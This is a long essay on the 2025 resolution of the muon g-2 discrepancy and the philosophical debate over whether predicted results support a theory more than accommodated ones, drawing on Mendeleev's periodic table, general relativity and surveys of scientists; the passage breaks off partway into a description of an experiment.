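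In 2025 physicists revised the theoretical value of the muon's magnetism, and a famous disagreement with the measured value disappeared. Paul Dirac's 1928 theory gives the muon's magnetic strength, in suitable units, as exactly 2. Particles that appear and vanish around the muon raise it by a little over 0.1 per cent. Undiscovered particles would contribute too, so a mismatch between the measured and calculated excess could be a sign of them. Physicists had suspected such a mismatch since measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the early 2000s.

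Measurements put half of the excess at 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5, in units of one hundred-billionth. Nearly all of this comes from electromagnetism, whose contribution physicists can calculate to within a fraction of a unit. The difficult part, about 7,100 units, is hadronic vacuum polarisation, which arises because a photon can briefly turn into quarks bound together by the strong nuclear force.

Physicists have two ways to calculate the effect of hadronic vacuum polarization on the muon's magnetism. The data-driven method uses a formula to calculate the effect from how often colliding electrons and positrons turn into strongly interacting particles at each energy. Lattice QCD uses supercomputers to simulate quarks on a grid of points in space and time. The version in *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues, 2024) has five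 free parameters, which are set from measurements such as the rate at which particles called pions decay. Neither method uses measurements of the muon's magnetism.

The Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, a collaboration that produces an agreed theoretical value, used collision data for its first report in 2020. When Fermilab announced its first result in 2021, the combined measurements were 4.2σ above that value. One lattice group had already published a higher figure in 2020 that almost closed the gap. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), which announced the Fermilab result, describes the lattice calculations as promising but in need of further scrutiny.

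Then in 2023 the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk published new collision data that disagreed with the older data. In the Initiative's second report, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) found the conflict too severe for a meaningful average of the collision data, and they had no scientific grounds for discarding any one experiment. Lattice calculations had improved in the meantime, so they used those instead.

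If one subtracts everything else from the measured value, the Standard Model needs about 7,170 ± 18 units of hadronic vacuum polarisation to match it:

| Calculation | Method | Result | Distance from 7,170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory Initiative, 2020 | Collision data | 6,931 ± 40 | 5.5σ |
| Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal group, 2020 | Lattice | 7,075 ± 55 | 1.6σ |
| Theory Initiative, 2025 | Average of lattice results | 7,132 ± 61 | 0.6σ |
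| Boccaletti and colleagues, latest version | Lattice, with under 5% from collision data | 7,151 ± 34 | 0.5σ |

With the 2020 value, the disagreement would by now have passed the 5σ threshold.

Several of the lattice calculations were blind. The RBC and UKQCD collaborations gave their analysis groups data multiplied by secret factors. In *The long-distance window of the hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2* (2024), four groups each did a full analysis and a fifth ran cross-checks on ratios from which the factor cancels. Pairs of groups then compared results and examined each other's methods, still without knowing the true scale, before the collaborations agreed on one method. In their previous study, *An update of Euclidean windows of the hadronic vacuum polarization* (2023), they froze the analysis before removing the last factor, and their result was 3.8σ from the data-driven value.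 A group at Mainz calls its calculation "fully blinded" in *The hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 at long distances* (2024).

Boccaletti and colleagues also worked blind, but they changed parts of the analysis during peer review, after seeing the answer. The changes seem to have had little effect. The result moved from 7,141 units in the first version to 7,151 in the latest, a shift of less than a third of the uncertainty.

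The lattice result is a fairly good prediction if we judge it by whether the theorists used the measured value, which matters more than whether they knew it. They did know it. The Initiative had intended to publish first, and posted its report on 28 May 2025, six days before Fermilab announced its final result. But Fermilab's results of 2021 and 2023 had already fixed the number closely, and the final one agreed with them. If the theorists had treated hadronic vacuum polarisation as a free parameter and set it to 7,170, the agreement would not have tested the theory. Instead they calculated it from parameters fixed by measurements of other particles, and several groups did so without being able to see where their answer would fall.

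However, the choice between the two methods was not blind. They gave different Standard Model values, so the theory had two chances to match the measurement, and the Initiative switched from the value that failed to the one that matched. Its stated reasons, that the collision experiments contradicted one another and the lattice groups agreed, would have applied whatever Fermilab had found. The Initiative could also have reached agreement by using only the CMD-3 collision data, but it did not. Still, nobody can say how quickly physicists would have given up the older method if it had matched the measurement.

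The disagreements in the collision data are still unexplained. For the part of the calculation that covers intermediate distances on the lattice, Boccaletti and colleagues' result is 1.3σ from the value based on CMD-3, 3.5σ from that based on the BaBar experiment in California and 6.2σ from that based on KLOE in Italy. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues found a 4.6σ conflict with the older collision data in a smaller term (*Lattice determination of the higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution*, 2026), but this is not really separate evidence, because both terms depend on the same underlying process. CMD-3, BaBar and KLOE measured the same reaction, so at least one of them must be wrong, but Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) describes the older calculations as apparently valid and the clash as a new puzzle.

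The agreement is also a weaker test of the theory than the precision of the measurement would allow. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) reports that the uncertainty of the 2025 theoretical value is several times that of the experiment. The two values differ by 38 ± 63 units, so undiscovered particles could still be adding 100 units undetected, but they are very unlikely to be adding the 250 that physicists thought they saw in 2021.

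## Whether the way a theory was built is evidence about it

Douglas and Magnus describe three scientists. The first makes a prediction from her theory, and an experiment confirms it. The second finds a result and alters his theory to fit it. The third does the same in private, then announces the result as a prediction, which comes true. The philosopher Michael Gardner compared this kind of deception to faking data. But suppose all three end up with the same theory and the same result. If the result supports the theory equally in each case, the third scientist lied about something that has no bearing on whether to believe the theory.

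The dispute is about how far an evaluator, someone who did not build the theory, should trust it. Strong predictivists think predicted data inherently support a theory more than accommodated data do, so the difference would remain even if the evaluator knew everything else. Weak predictivists think a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit, such as a reliable method, so learning of the prediction helps the evaluator only if she can't see that merit directly. The null support thesis is an extreme form of the strong view. Most predictivists now hold the weak view.

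### The case that history makes no difference

Keynes pointed out that people who predict usually have independent reasons for their theory. Howson turned this into an argument about prior probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of one half. The first implies a particular result. The second has a free parameter with ten equally probable values, only one of which gives the result, so the version with that value starts at one twentieth. The result eliminates the other nine versions but leaves the odds at ten to one for the first theory over the remaining version, so the first theory is now 91 per cent probable.

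The theory that predicted the result is now much more probable than the one that accommodated it. But the evaluator used only what the two theories imply and how probable they were beforehand. She did not need to know what data either theorist had seen when building the theory.

In 1994 Robin Collins attacked a common argument for predictivism. According to this argument, if a theorist built a theory to fit a result, that explains why it fits, but if she did not use the result, only the theory's truth can explain the fit. Collins answered that a theory implies a result as a matter of logic, so no fact about the theory's author can make it do so, just as twelve is divisible by three whoever picks the number. Dellsén adds that being designed to fit and being true are not competing explanations. Someone who reads the width of a desk off a tape measure chooses an estimate to fit the reading,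 and that estimate can also be right.

These arguments succeed against strong predictivism, but Howson's argument compares two theories, whereas the three scientists share one. Some philosophers have argued that the history cannot matter when the theory is the same, because a theory's probability given the evidence depends only on the theory and the evidence. But the evidence can include the fact that someone predicted the result, as Maher pointed out in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). Collins conceded that learning that fact can tell us something about the theory's structure. Keynes and Howson wrote before philosophers had separated the two kinds of predictivism, so it is unclear whether they would have rejected the weak kind.

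### Ninety-nine coin tosses

In Maher's example, someone tosses an ordinary-looking coin 99 times, and the results look random. A man who has watched lists the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. In a second case, a woman writes down 100 results before the first toss. The first 99 tosses match her list, which also has heads for the 100th. The lists and the data are the same in both cases, but the people Maher asked gave the man's prediction a probability of about one half and the woman's a probability near one.

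Suppose the evaluator began by thinking there was one chance in a billion that the woman had a reliable way of foretelling the tosses. If she was only guessing, the chance that she would get all 99 right was 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1.6 in 10³⁰. The odds that she has a method are therefore now

10⁻⁹ / (1.6 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ to 1

Even 30 correct calls would have made it slightly more probable than not that the caller had a method, and 40 would have raised the probability to 99.9 per cent. The man was certain to read back the 99 results correctly whether or not he had a method, so his chance of having one is still one in a billion, and his call for the 100th toss is almost certainly a guess.

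Maher proved the result for methods that are either perfect or no better than chance, and later extended it to methods in between. The proof assumes that the evaluator is unsure how reliable the method is. If the evaluator already knows that it is perfect or useless, she learns nothing about it from the woman's record. Maher also gives an odd case in which accommodation is better evidence. An experimenter tosses the coin 100 times in secret and lets a subject see the first 99 results only if the last was heads, so a subject who sees them has reason to expect that the last was heads.

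Ordinary people seem to reason as Maher suggests. *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?* presented people with a medical case and found tentative signs that they favoured the account that had predicted the evidence. They also thought the doctor who made the prediction was more reliable.

Marc Lange changed one detail of the example. Suppose the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and both lists continue the alternation to the 100th toss. It now hardly matters who predicted the tosses and who watched them. Even if the evaluator initially gave a one-in-a-billion chance that something was making the coin alternate, the 99 tosses alone make her almost certain of it, so she does not need anyone's record as a forecaster.

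Lange concludes that the deciding factor is whether a theory is an arbitrary conjunction. A random-looking list seems to be one, so 99 correct entries are no evidence about the last. The woman's success suggests that something we have not noticed connects the entries. Lange thinks that theorists who fit known data tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions, and he cites the contraction that Lorentz added to his theory of moving bodies. But Le Verrier also proposed his new planet to fit known data, and it was not an arbitrary addition to Newton's law. A few cases are not enough to establish the tendency.

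Worrall replies to both philosophers in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*. He argues that the order of theory and evidence plays no scientifically significant part in Maher's account. He regards that account as a poorly formulated version of his own, in which data support a core theory that supplies a reason for them. Nobody can see any such reason in the woman's list, so her record has to substitute for one. Scientists usually publish their reasons, so the coin caller is a poor model for them. Howson and Allan Franklin had also disputed Maher's use of the example, and Howson was still defending their analysis in his 2007 *Reply to Hudson*.

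Balmer gave no reason for his formula, so he resembles the coin caller more than most scientists do. But his readers could test the formula itself and did not have to ask whether he was good at guessing.

### Judging the theorist

Roger White accepts that a theory's fit with data needs no causal explanation. Pizzochero and Ratti quote his description of a theory as a proposition that "cannot be molded into shape to fit the data", which means that theorists select theories rather than shape them. But we can still ask why a theorist selected one that fits. She may have chosen it because it fits, or her methods may have aimed reliably at the truth. If she chose it because it fits, its success is no more evidence of reliable methods than an arrow in the middle of a target is evidence of good aim when somebody painted the target around it. If we know that she did not choose it for its fit, its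 success is evidence that her methods are reliable.

White calls his view strong predictivism because he thinks that even a fully informed scientist would learn something from a prediction. Scientists cannot be sure how reliable their instruments are, or their principles for weighing evidence. If these principles lead them to theories that predict correctly, they have reason to trust the principles more. Prediction is still a sign of something else, namely how reliable the principles are, but the evaluator could not see this directly, however much they read.

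The objection to White is that science has many archers, so some may hit the target by luck. If a billion people each guessed 30 coin tosses, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one got them all right by luck. Someone who heard only about the winner would have almost no reason to think that anyone can predict coin tosses. But if one person had been picked in advance and got all 30 right, a one-in-a-billion chance that this person could predict coin tosses would rise to about even. Syrjänen (2022) argues in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that successful theories are often like the winner, because many theorists make attempts over a long time and the failures are forgotten. A long enough run of successes would be hard to explain this way, since even a billion guessers would be unlikely to produce 99 correct calls in a row, but few theories have such a record.

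Eric Barnes thinks White and others should ask on what grounds a theorist endorses her theory, rather than how she arrived at it. He holds that it does not matter whether she got it from the data or in a dream. By endorsing a theory, he means publicly giving it a probability high enough to stake one's reputation on. On his account, a result counts as predicted if her grounds do not include having observed it, and the prediction is stronger when she endorses the theory more confidently.

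In his thought experiments, an evaluator called Eva hears from Peter, who endorses a theory without using a certain result, or from Alex, who uses it. To illustrate one of them with invented numbers, suppose the result is certain if the theory is true and has a probability of one tenth if it is false, so observing it multiplies the odds on the theory by ten. Peter gives the theory 90 per cent before he knows the result, and Alex gives it 90 per cent afterwards. Alex would have given odds of only 0.9 to 1, or 47 per cent, without the result, and Peter should give 90 to 1, or about 99 per cent, once he learns it. If Eva thinks the two equally competent, she should trust the theory more after hearing from Peter, because his other reasons were evidently ten times as strong as Alex's.

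Barnes adds that the correct prediction also supports those other reasons, while accommodation would not. His account also covers less careful scientists, who may give a theory more credit than the evidence warrants when they are under pressure to defend it. Eva can protect herself by discounting endorsements made after the result was known.

Keynes could accept most of this, since the advantage comes from Peter's other reasons. If Peter published them, Eva could weigh them herself. Barnes's account is most useful when she can't, as can happen because no scientist has the time or training to check all the arguments in a neighbouring field. The philosopher David Harker accepts that some weak forms of predictivism may be correct but suggests dropping the term. He worries that it leads people to rate prediction above other signs of a good theory, including the endorsement of reliable scientists.

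### Fudging and overfitting

Peter Lipton argued that accommodation tempts theorists to fudge. A theorist who has to reach a known result may distort the theory, which makes it less simple, or choose convenient auxiliary hypotheses, which weakens the connection between the theory and the result. She cannot do this for a result she does not know. Lipton thought evaluators should consider this history even though they can look for the fudge itself, because support for a theory is "translucent, not transparent". Scientists judge only imperfectly how natural an assumption is, especially their own, so knowing that a theory was built to fit a result is a useful warning.

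He thought the warning mattered most for complicated theories. It was better for general relativity to predict the advance of Mercury's perihelion than to accommodate it, because the theory has many places where an adjustment could go unnoticed. With a simple generalisation, such as that all sparrows use a certain courtship song, it hardly matters whether the naturalist thought of it after observing ten sparrows or fifty.

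Syrjänen notes that Lipton gave no way to compare amounts of fudging and no evidence that fudging deceives scientists in practice. Some fudges are obvious, such as Newton's allowance for water vapour, since nothing in his theory of sound required the amount he chose. Lipton's argument needs cases in which experts examined a theory, missed the fudge, and would have caught it by asking what the theorist knew when building it.

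Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more exact version of the worry. Penny fits a curve to the first part of a set of data and then predicts the second part accurately. Annie fits a curve to all of it. The evaluator wants the curve that will be more accurate on fresh data. As Syrjänen recounts, the answer depends on what else she knows:

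| What the evaluator knows | Which curve to prefer |
|---|---|
| Penny and Annie proposed the same one | Neither |
| Both curves and their Akaike scores | The one with the higher score |
| Each curve passes exactly through all the points it was fitted to | Penny's |
| Each has the best Akaike score on the data its author used | Annie's |
| Neither the curves nor the methods | Penny's |

How a theory was built adds no evidence in either row. In the first, the same curve will predict equally well whoever proposed it. In the second, the Akaike criterion already measures what the evaluator wants to know.

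In the third row both scientists have overfitted, but Penny cannot have fitted errors in data she had not seen. In the fourth, both have guarded against overfitting, and Annie does better because she used more data. In the least-squares example, doubling the fitted measurements from ten to twenty cuts the two-parameter formula's average squared prediction error on new measurements from 1.2 to 1.1. Only the last row depends on the evaluator knowing neither the curves nor the methods. In that case, Penny's success is a reason to think that she avoided overfitting, while Annie's close fit is no reason to think that she did.

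Hitchcock and Sober do not say how often scientists are in each position. Their argument rests on two inequalities between probabilities, and the philosopher Lee finds no good reason to accept the second. Syrjänen takes Lee's criticism to mean that prediction has an advantage in even fewer cases than Hitchcock and Sober thought.

Penny's success is evidence that her curve is not overfitted only if overfitting would have spoiled her predictions. A formula with eight parameters fitted to ten measurements has an average squared prediction error 50 per cent larger than one with two parameters, so a successful prediction is informative. With 100 measurements, the error is only about 6 per cent larger, so the evaluator could hardly tell the formulas apart by their predictions, though the overfitting also does little harm.

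### Other ways to avoid the same faults

Douglas and Magnus think Hitchcock and Sober concede too much. Because the Akaike criterion depends on assumptions that scientists often cannot check, Douglas and Magnus hold that a successful prediction gives extra assurance even when the evaluator knows the curve and its score. They extend the point beyond curves because scientists infer patterns from data, theories from patterns, and broader frameworks from theories, and prediction can expose a different kind of mistake at each step. They therefore doubt that there is a single reason why prediction is valuable.

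Syrjänen replies that overfitting has several remedies, and that prediction is seldom the best. Scientists normally publish their models and methods. Cross-validation needs fewer assumptions than Akaike's criterion, and a large sample or a strong effect makes overfitting unimportant. In an example Syrjänen takes from Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall, five factors unrelated to one another each have a correlation of 0.4 with the quantity of interest. With 200 observations, the share of variation that the fitted model explains is within about 0.01 of its true value.

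Syrjänen also separates the value of prediction from the value of having more data. Suppose two laboratories have each collected 200 observations. One researcher fits and cross-validates a model on the first set and then predicts the second fairly well. Another fits and cross-validates a similar model on all 400. Both researchers have used the same data. Syrjänen sees no good reason to prefer the first model, and thinks the second may be slightly better because it was fitted to more data.

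The argument is convincing for these two researchers, but less so in a real case that Syrjänen cites. Liem and colleagues trained a model to estimate people's ages from brain scans. Cross-validation put its typical error at about four years, but the error was about twice as large on scans from another country, made with a different scanner. Training on the original scans and some of the new ones gave better results. Syrjänen is right that this shows the value of accommodating more varied data. But cross-validation on the original scans had given no sign of the problem, which the researchers found by testing the model on data they had not used.

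Mayo's concern about searching through many hypotheses also depends on what the evaluator can find out. She would accept a hypothesis found by searching if the report gave the true chance of error, for example when a researcher has a large sample and only a few variables. Prediction does not remove the problem by itself, because a researcher can make twenty predictions and publish only the one that succeeds.

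Syrjänen concludes that prediction has at best a modest advantage in limited circumstances, and that more accommodated data can often outweigh it. This seems right for overfitting when scientists describe their methods fully. It is more doubtful for searching through many analyses, because methods sections usually leave out the ones that researchers abandoned.

### Data that suit the theory too well

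Lipton worried that theorists would distort a theory to fit the data, whereas Dellsén worries that they will distort the data themselves. A scientist who has published a prediction has a motive to make it come true. One who is still looking for a theory has no such motive to fake data, because she can choose a theory that fits whatever she finds. Accommodated data are therefore more likely to be accurate than predicted data, other things being equal, and so support the theory more strongly.

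The second step uses a rule that Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence. The evaluator works out how probable the theory would be if the data were accurate and if they were not, and averages the two:

*P*(theory) = *P*(theory, if accurate) × *P*(accurate) + *P*(theory, if not) × *P*(not accurate)

Suppose that a theory would be 80 per cent probable if the data are accurate and 30 per cent probable if they are not. If the evaluator is 98 per cent sure that accommodated data are accurate, the theory's probability is 79 per cent. If she is 95 per cent sure that predicted data are accurate, it is 77.5 per cent. The difference grows as she becomes less sure of the predicted data. If she were only 70 per cent sure of them, the theory's probability would be 65 per cent.

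It is sometimes reasonable to suspect that scientists have distorted their data to fit their expectations. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity implied that yellow peas should outnumber green ones by 3 to 1, and he reported 3.01 to 1. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher concluded that someone, probably an assistant, had falsified most of Mendel's data to agree with his expectations. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön invented semiconductor experiments and was caught because different sets of his data contained identical noise. The distortion need not be deliberate. After René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, in 1903, more than 40 French scientists reported seeing its effects, though it does not exist. In surveys that Dellsén cites, 2 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14 per cent said they knew of colleagues who had.

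Dellsén does not reject weak predictivism. The advantage of prediction and the advantage he sees in accommodation arise when the evaluator lacks different information. Accommodation is better when she knows how reliable the theorist's method is but not whether the data were manipulated, and prediction is better when she collected the data herself but knows nothing about the method. Usually she is unsure of both, and Dellsén sees no general way to tell which advantage is greater. He suggests this may be why scientists have often shown no preference for predicted results.

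His argument applies to a narrower class of data than he says. By his own definition, general relativity predicted the advance of Mercury's perihelion, but nobody could have faked the measurements to suit Einstein, because astronomers had made them decades earlier. A theory can also accommodate a fact that nobody has yet observed, as in Campbell and Vinci's case, and an observer could still fake the observation. Data are safe from this kind of fraud when they are older than the theory, whether or not the theorist used them.

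### What the evaluator can see

Most of these philosophers agree on more than their labels suggest, and they differ mainly over how much a real evaluator can learn without asking whether the data were predicted. Collins, like Hitchcock and Sober, accepts that a prediction can be informative to someone who does not know what the theory says or how its author found it. White and Lipton maintain that even experts cannot see everything that matters.

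Someone judging a theory can usually read it, and Lange's alternating coin and the second row of Hitchcock and Sober's table show that this is sometimes enough. Reading is much less useful for a neural network such as ESM-2, because nobody can judge 650 million weights by inspecting them. Most of the evidence then comes from the network's accuracy on data not used to develop it.

If a theory sets a coin's chance of heads at 0.42, a Bayesian can allow for hidden fitting by giving the theory a low prior probability, because everyone understands the alternatives. This is much harder for a theory such as inflation, because experts disagree about which observations it could have fitted.

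An evaluator knows least about the search, meaning the hypotheses and analyses that the theorist tried and dropped. The third scientist's lie hides this search, so her readers think that her theory survived a test it could have failed, when she may have chosen it from twenty candidates because it fitted the data. The lie would not mislead a reader who had her complete notebooks. Douglas and Magnus argue that no scientist ever has such complete information, so the mistake is to imagine a perfectly informed evaluator, not to accept predictivism. This is a good reply to anyone who says that prediction never matters in practice. But it also means that the value of prediction depends on the quality of scientific records, and would shrink if researchers reported everything they tried. Similarly, in Chen's model of theorists who announce an idea before or after seeing the data, prediction has value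 only because nobody can tell good theorists from bad ones.

It is often hard to find out which data a theorist used, so an evaluator may know only whether the theory or the data came first. If the theorist published the theory before anyone collected the data, she cannot have adjusted it to fit them, but the evaluator still has to ask whether anyone faked the data to suit the theory. If the data came first, nobody can have faked them for that purpose, but the evaluator still has to ask how much freedom the theorist had to adjust the theory to fit them.

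## How scientists have weighed predicted and already known results

Philosophers on both sides of the dispute over prediction have appealed to how scientists judge theories. Historians have checked some of these claims against what scientists wrote at the time, and a few researchers have asked scientists and members of the public directly.

### Mendeleev's gaps

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements, a little over sixty of them, in order of atomic weight and saw that similar chemical properties recurred at regular intervals. The next known element after zinc (atomic weight 65) was arsenic (75). Arsenic behaves like phosphorus, but placing it directly after zinc would have put it in the same group as aluminium. Mendeleev therefore left two places empty between them, for elements with weights of about 68 and 70, and another at 45. By 1871 he had named the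 missing elements and described them in detail. Chemists discovered all three: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886.

Mendeleev worked out the details from neighbouring elements. Germanium's place lies between silicon, with an atomic weight of 28, and tin, at 118. The average of the two is 73, and Mendeleev settled on 72. The next table compares some of his predictions with modern measurements.

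| Property | Gallium, forecast | Gallium, measured | Germanium, forecast | Germanium, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 68 | 69.7 | 72 | 72.6 |
| Density (grams per cubic centimetre) | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Melting point | Between indium's 157°C and aluminium's 660°C | 30°C | High | 938°C |

*Prediction and the Periodic Table* (Scerri and Worrall, 2001) lists several of Mendeleev's failed predictions. Gallium's melting point is far too low, and hydrogen sulphide does not precipitate scandium, although Mendeleev had said it would. Scerri and Worrall also count germanium's melting point against him, because he had called the element refractory, or hard to melt. That seems harsh, since germanium melts at 938°C, between silicon and tin.

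Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium from the lines in its spectrum, without knowing of Mendeleev's forecast. He first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev wrote that it should be about 5.9, and Lecoq de Boisbaudran purified his sample and got 5.9. Dellsén worries about scientists adjusting data to suit a prediction, but Scerri and Worrall think it very unlikely that Lecoq de Boisbaudran did so, since he went on insisting that Mendeleev's work had played no part in the discovery. Later measurements have also confirmed the higher figure.

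Mendeleev made many other predictions. *Mendeleev's predictions* counts eleven that he offered without elaboration and that were less uniformly successful. It attributes the failures to his rigid adherence to the structure of his table and his failure to allow for the lanthanides, a run of very similar heavy metals. Scerri and Worrall list five later successes, including polonium and francium, and four failures.

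One of Mendeleev's failed predictions was an element lighter than hydrogen. He believed that light travels through an ether, and in 1904 he proposed that the ether was an unreactive gas like helium and argon. Xenon was 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon 9.5 times as heavy as helium. He extended this series to guess that helium was 23.6 times as heavy as the ether gas, which gave the gas an atomic weight of 0.17. No such element exists. He had also predicted germanium from its neighbours, but germanium had known elements on every side, whereas the ether gas lay beyond the edge of the table.

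People who remember only Mendeleev's successful predictions of gallium, scandium and germanium overrate his method, because some of his other predictions failed. But most of the failures came to light after 1886, so they cannot have affected what chemists thought of the periodic table while those three elements were being discovered.

### What persuaded the chemists?

Maher, who devised the coin-toss example with the man and woman, also used Mendeleev's periodic table as an example. He argued that chemists doubted the table in 1871, when it covered 62 known elements, but confidently expected germanium after gallium and scandium were discovered. He thought two more elements were too few to explain the change unless chemists gave predicted elements special weight. Peter Lipton agreed that sixty accommodations "paled next to two predictions". Both cited the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society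 gave Mendeleev in 1882.

Scerri and Worrall looked up the Royal Society's citation for the Davy Medal, which Mendeleev shared with the German chemist Lothar Meyer. Meyer's table was almost the same, but he had predicted no elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" in the properties of elements already known and does not mention the new ones. Barnes still held that only the predicted elements could confirm the background beliefs behind Mendeleev's work. Scerri replied that, in that case, the Society's failure to mention them would be puzzling. The citation is good evidence that the predictions did not win the medal, though they may have impressed chemists in other ways.

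In 1996 the historian Stephen Brush published a broader survey of chemistry journals and textbooks. In earlier studies he had found no case where scientists gave extra credit for prediction, but he concluded that chemists had done so for the periodic law. They mentioned the law much more often after the discovery of gallium, which Mendeleev had predicted. Brush judged that they gave a predicted element more credit than a known one that fitted the table, "but not thirty-one times as much", where 31 is the ratio of 62 known elements to two predicted ones.

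Brush nevertheless ranked the reasons chemists gave for accepting the law differently, with the pattern among known elements first, Mendeleev's corrections to accepted atomic weights second, and the new elements third. Scerri and Worrall object that if the known elements were the main reason, chemists should have taken notice before 1875. They also cite Brush's own counts as evidence against him. Among publications that mentioned the law, 132 of 197 journal articles from 1871 to 1890 and 33 of 76 textbooks left out the successful predictions.

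These counts do not settle much, since a textbook writer can explain the law without explaining why chemists believed it. Brush's two findings are also compatible, because the discovery of gallium could have made chemists look at the table and the known elements could then have convinced them.

Other evidence is mixed. In 1877 the English chemist William Crookes wrote that chemists should await germanium with "anxious interest" for the light it would throw on the theory. He seems to have been unsure how this test would turn out, but he also thought that the known groups of elements gave the table powerful support. By contrast, Kragh (2011), in *The Periodic Table in a National Context*, finds that the prediction of new elements was the main reason many Danish chemists were attracted to the system.

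Mendeleev's corrections to atomic weights show that a theory can risk being wrong without predicting anything unknown. Chemists knew that about 4.7 grams of beryllium combine with 35.5 grams of chlorine, the weight of one chlorine atom on their scale. If a beryllium atom combined with three chlorine atoms, its weight was about 14, but if it combined with two, its weight was 9.4. Many chemists preferred 14, which would have put beryllium next to nitrogen, where the periodic table had no room for it. Mendeleev insisted on 9.4. Lars Nilson and Otto Pettersson later measured the density of beryllium chloride gas and found that each molecule contained two chlorine atoms. Brush and his critics agree that a success like this should count as much as finding a new element.

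Scerri and Worrall give similar weight to argon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing. When chemists discovered it in the 1890s, the periodic table had no place for it, so they added a new column. They soon found neon, krypton and xenon, which belonged in the same column.

They also ask whether gallium would have supported the table less if someone had found it in 1868. Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered it independently of Mendeleev, so the date was an accident as far as the table was concerned. Mendeleev needed no facts about gallium to draw up the table, because zinc and arsenic alone required a gap between them. This argument is convincing for a chemist who follows it. For a reader who does not, the only assurance that Mendeleev did not use gallium is that nobody had yet found it.

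Pulkkinen (2018), in *The Value of Completeness*, thinks that Mendeleev's case supports neither side. His periodic table included a row giving the typical oxide formula for each column, and this row guided his predictions. He had to accommodate the known elements before he could predict others.

### Starlight and Mercury's orbit

General relativity is a better test of whether scientists give extra credit for prediction, because it explained a known result, the advance of Mercury's orbit, and predicted a new one, the bending of starlight. *Why was Relativity Accepted?* (Brush, 1999) compares the weight scientists gave to each.

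The 1919 eclipse made Einstein famous, and many scientists admitted that it had brought general relativity to their attention. But in the first two or three years, most physicists who published comments gave equal weight to the bending of light, which Einstein had predicted, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which was already known. Those who preferred the bending of light thought its measurements were more definitive. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to regard Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence because the observations were more accurate and the calculation tested a deeper part of the theory.

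Brush argues that light bending was less secure evidence for general relativity than Mercury's orbit, because the bending was new and theorists had had little time to look for other explanations of it. They had tried for decades to explain Mercury's orbit within Newton's theory and had failed, which made it unlikely that anyone would find another good explanation.

American astronomers gave the bending of light more weight than physicists did. Several, including W. W. Campbell at the Lick Observatory in California, did not understand the theory and at first doubted it, but they had the instruments to test it. They defended it after Campbell confirmed the prediction at the 1922 eclipse. With one exception, Brush found no sign that they valued the result because Einstein had predicted it. They trusted their own measurements and had reputations to protect.

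Brush cautions that the comparison is not quite fair, because the observations differed in quality as well as in date. He adds that physicists often use "prediction" for anything they can deduce from a theory, including facts they already know, so a physicist who praised relativity's "three predictions" was not necessarily praising foresight.

A 1915 letter from Einstein to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld suggests that Einstein used Mercury's orbit to choose among possible equations for general relativity. If so, the usual story that he built the theory without it is wrong. Only Einstein and Sommerfeld knew this at the time, so other physicists could not have discounted the Mercury result for that reason. They may not have needed to, because the finished theory contains no number that Einstein could have adjusted to fit Mercury.

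According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brush reached similar conclusions about Hannes Alfvén's theories of electrified gas in space and about the revival of the big bang theory. *Explanation v. Prediction* reports that his general claim extends even to predictions quite different in kind from the facts that prompted a theory. Lipton objected with the example of Halley's comet. Edmond Halley's theory fitted three earlier appearances, but Lipton thought the comet's return as predicted counted for far more than all three. Brush complained that Lipton offered too little historical evidence that such successes had changed scientists' minds.

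### Asking scientists directly

Historians have to infer a scientific community's views from what a few members wrote. Schindler instead surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, asking them: "What do you think is better evidence for a scientific theory?" They could choose new phenomena that the theory correctly predicts, known phenomena that it explains, or neither.

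| Group | New phenomena | Neither | Known phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 54.7% | 33.6% | 11.7% |
| Philosophers | 54.7% | 32.6% | 12.8% |
| Social scientists | 36.4% | 42.5% | 21.1% |

The figure of 54.7 per cent, from 214 people, has a margin of error of about seven points, so the survey does not show that most natural scientists prefer predictions. But those with a preference chose predictions nearly five times as often as known facts. The difference between natural and social scientists is too large to be due to sampling chance. Schindler suggests that social scientists may undervalue prediction or may be realistic about how hard it is to predict societies.

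More than half of the natural and social scientists surveyed also agreed that having many free parameters marks a hypothesis as ad hoc. Respondents who would ban ad hoc hypotheses were especially likely to call them untestable, and Schindler wonders whether they learned this from Popper.

Schindler recruited people through email lists, social media and heads of departments, and those who answered may care about such questions more than most scientists do. He also deliberately left open whether the theory in the question had been adjusted to fit the known phenomena, because some people may value predictions as protection against hidden adjustment. But this means that someone who voted for new phenomena could still think that a known fact counts just as much when nobody used it to build the theory. Physicists can therefore prefer predictions in general and still rank Mercury's orbit above the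 bending of light.

### Two doctors

*Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?* reports an experiment in which 101 members of the public read about a patient with two doctors. One doctor diagnosed a fictional disease from the symptoms and correctly predicted which three of twenty routine tests would come back positive. The other diagnosed a different disease after seeing the same results. Participants rated how probable each disease was and how reliable each doctor was, from 0 to 100.

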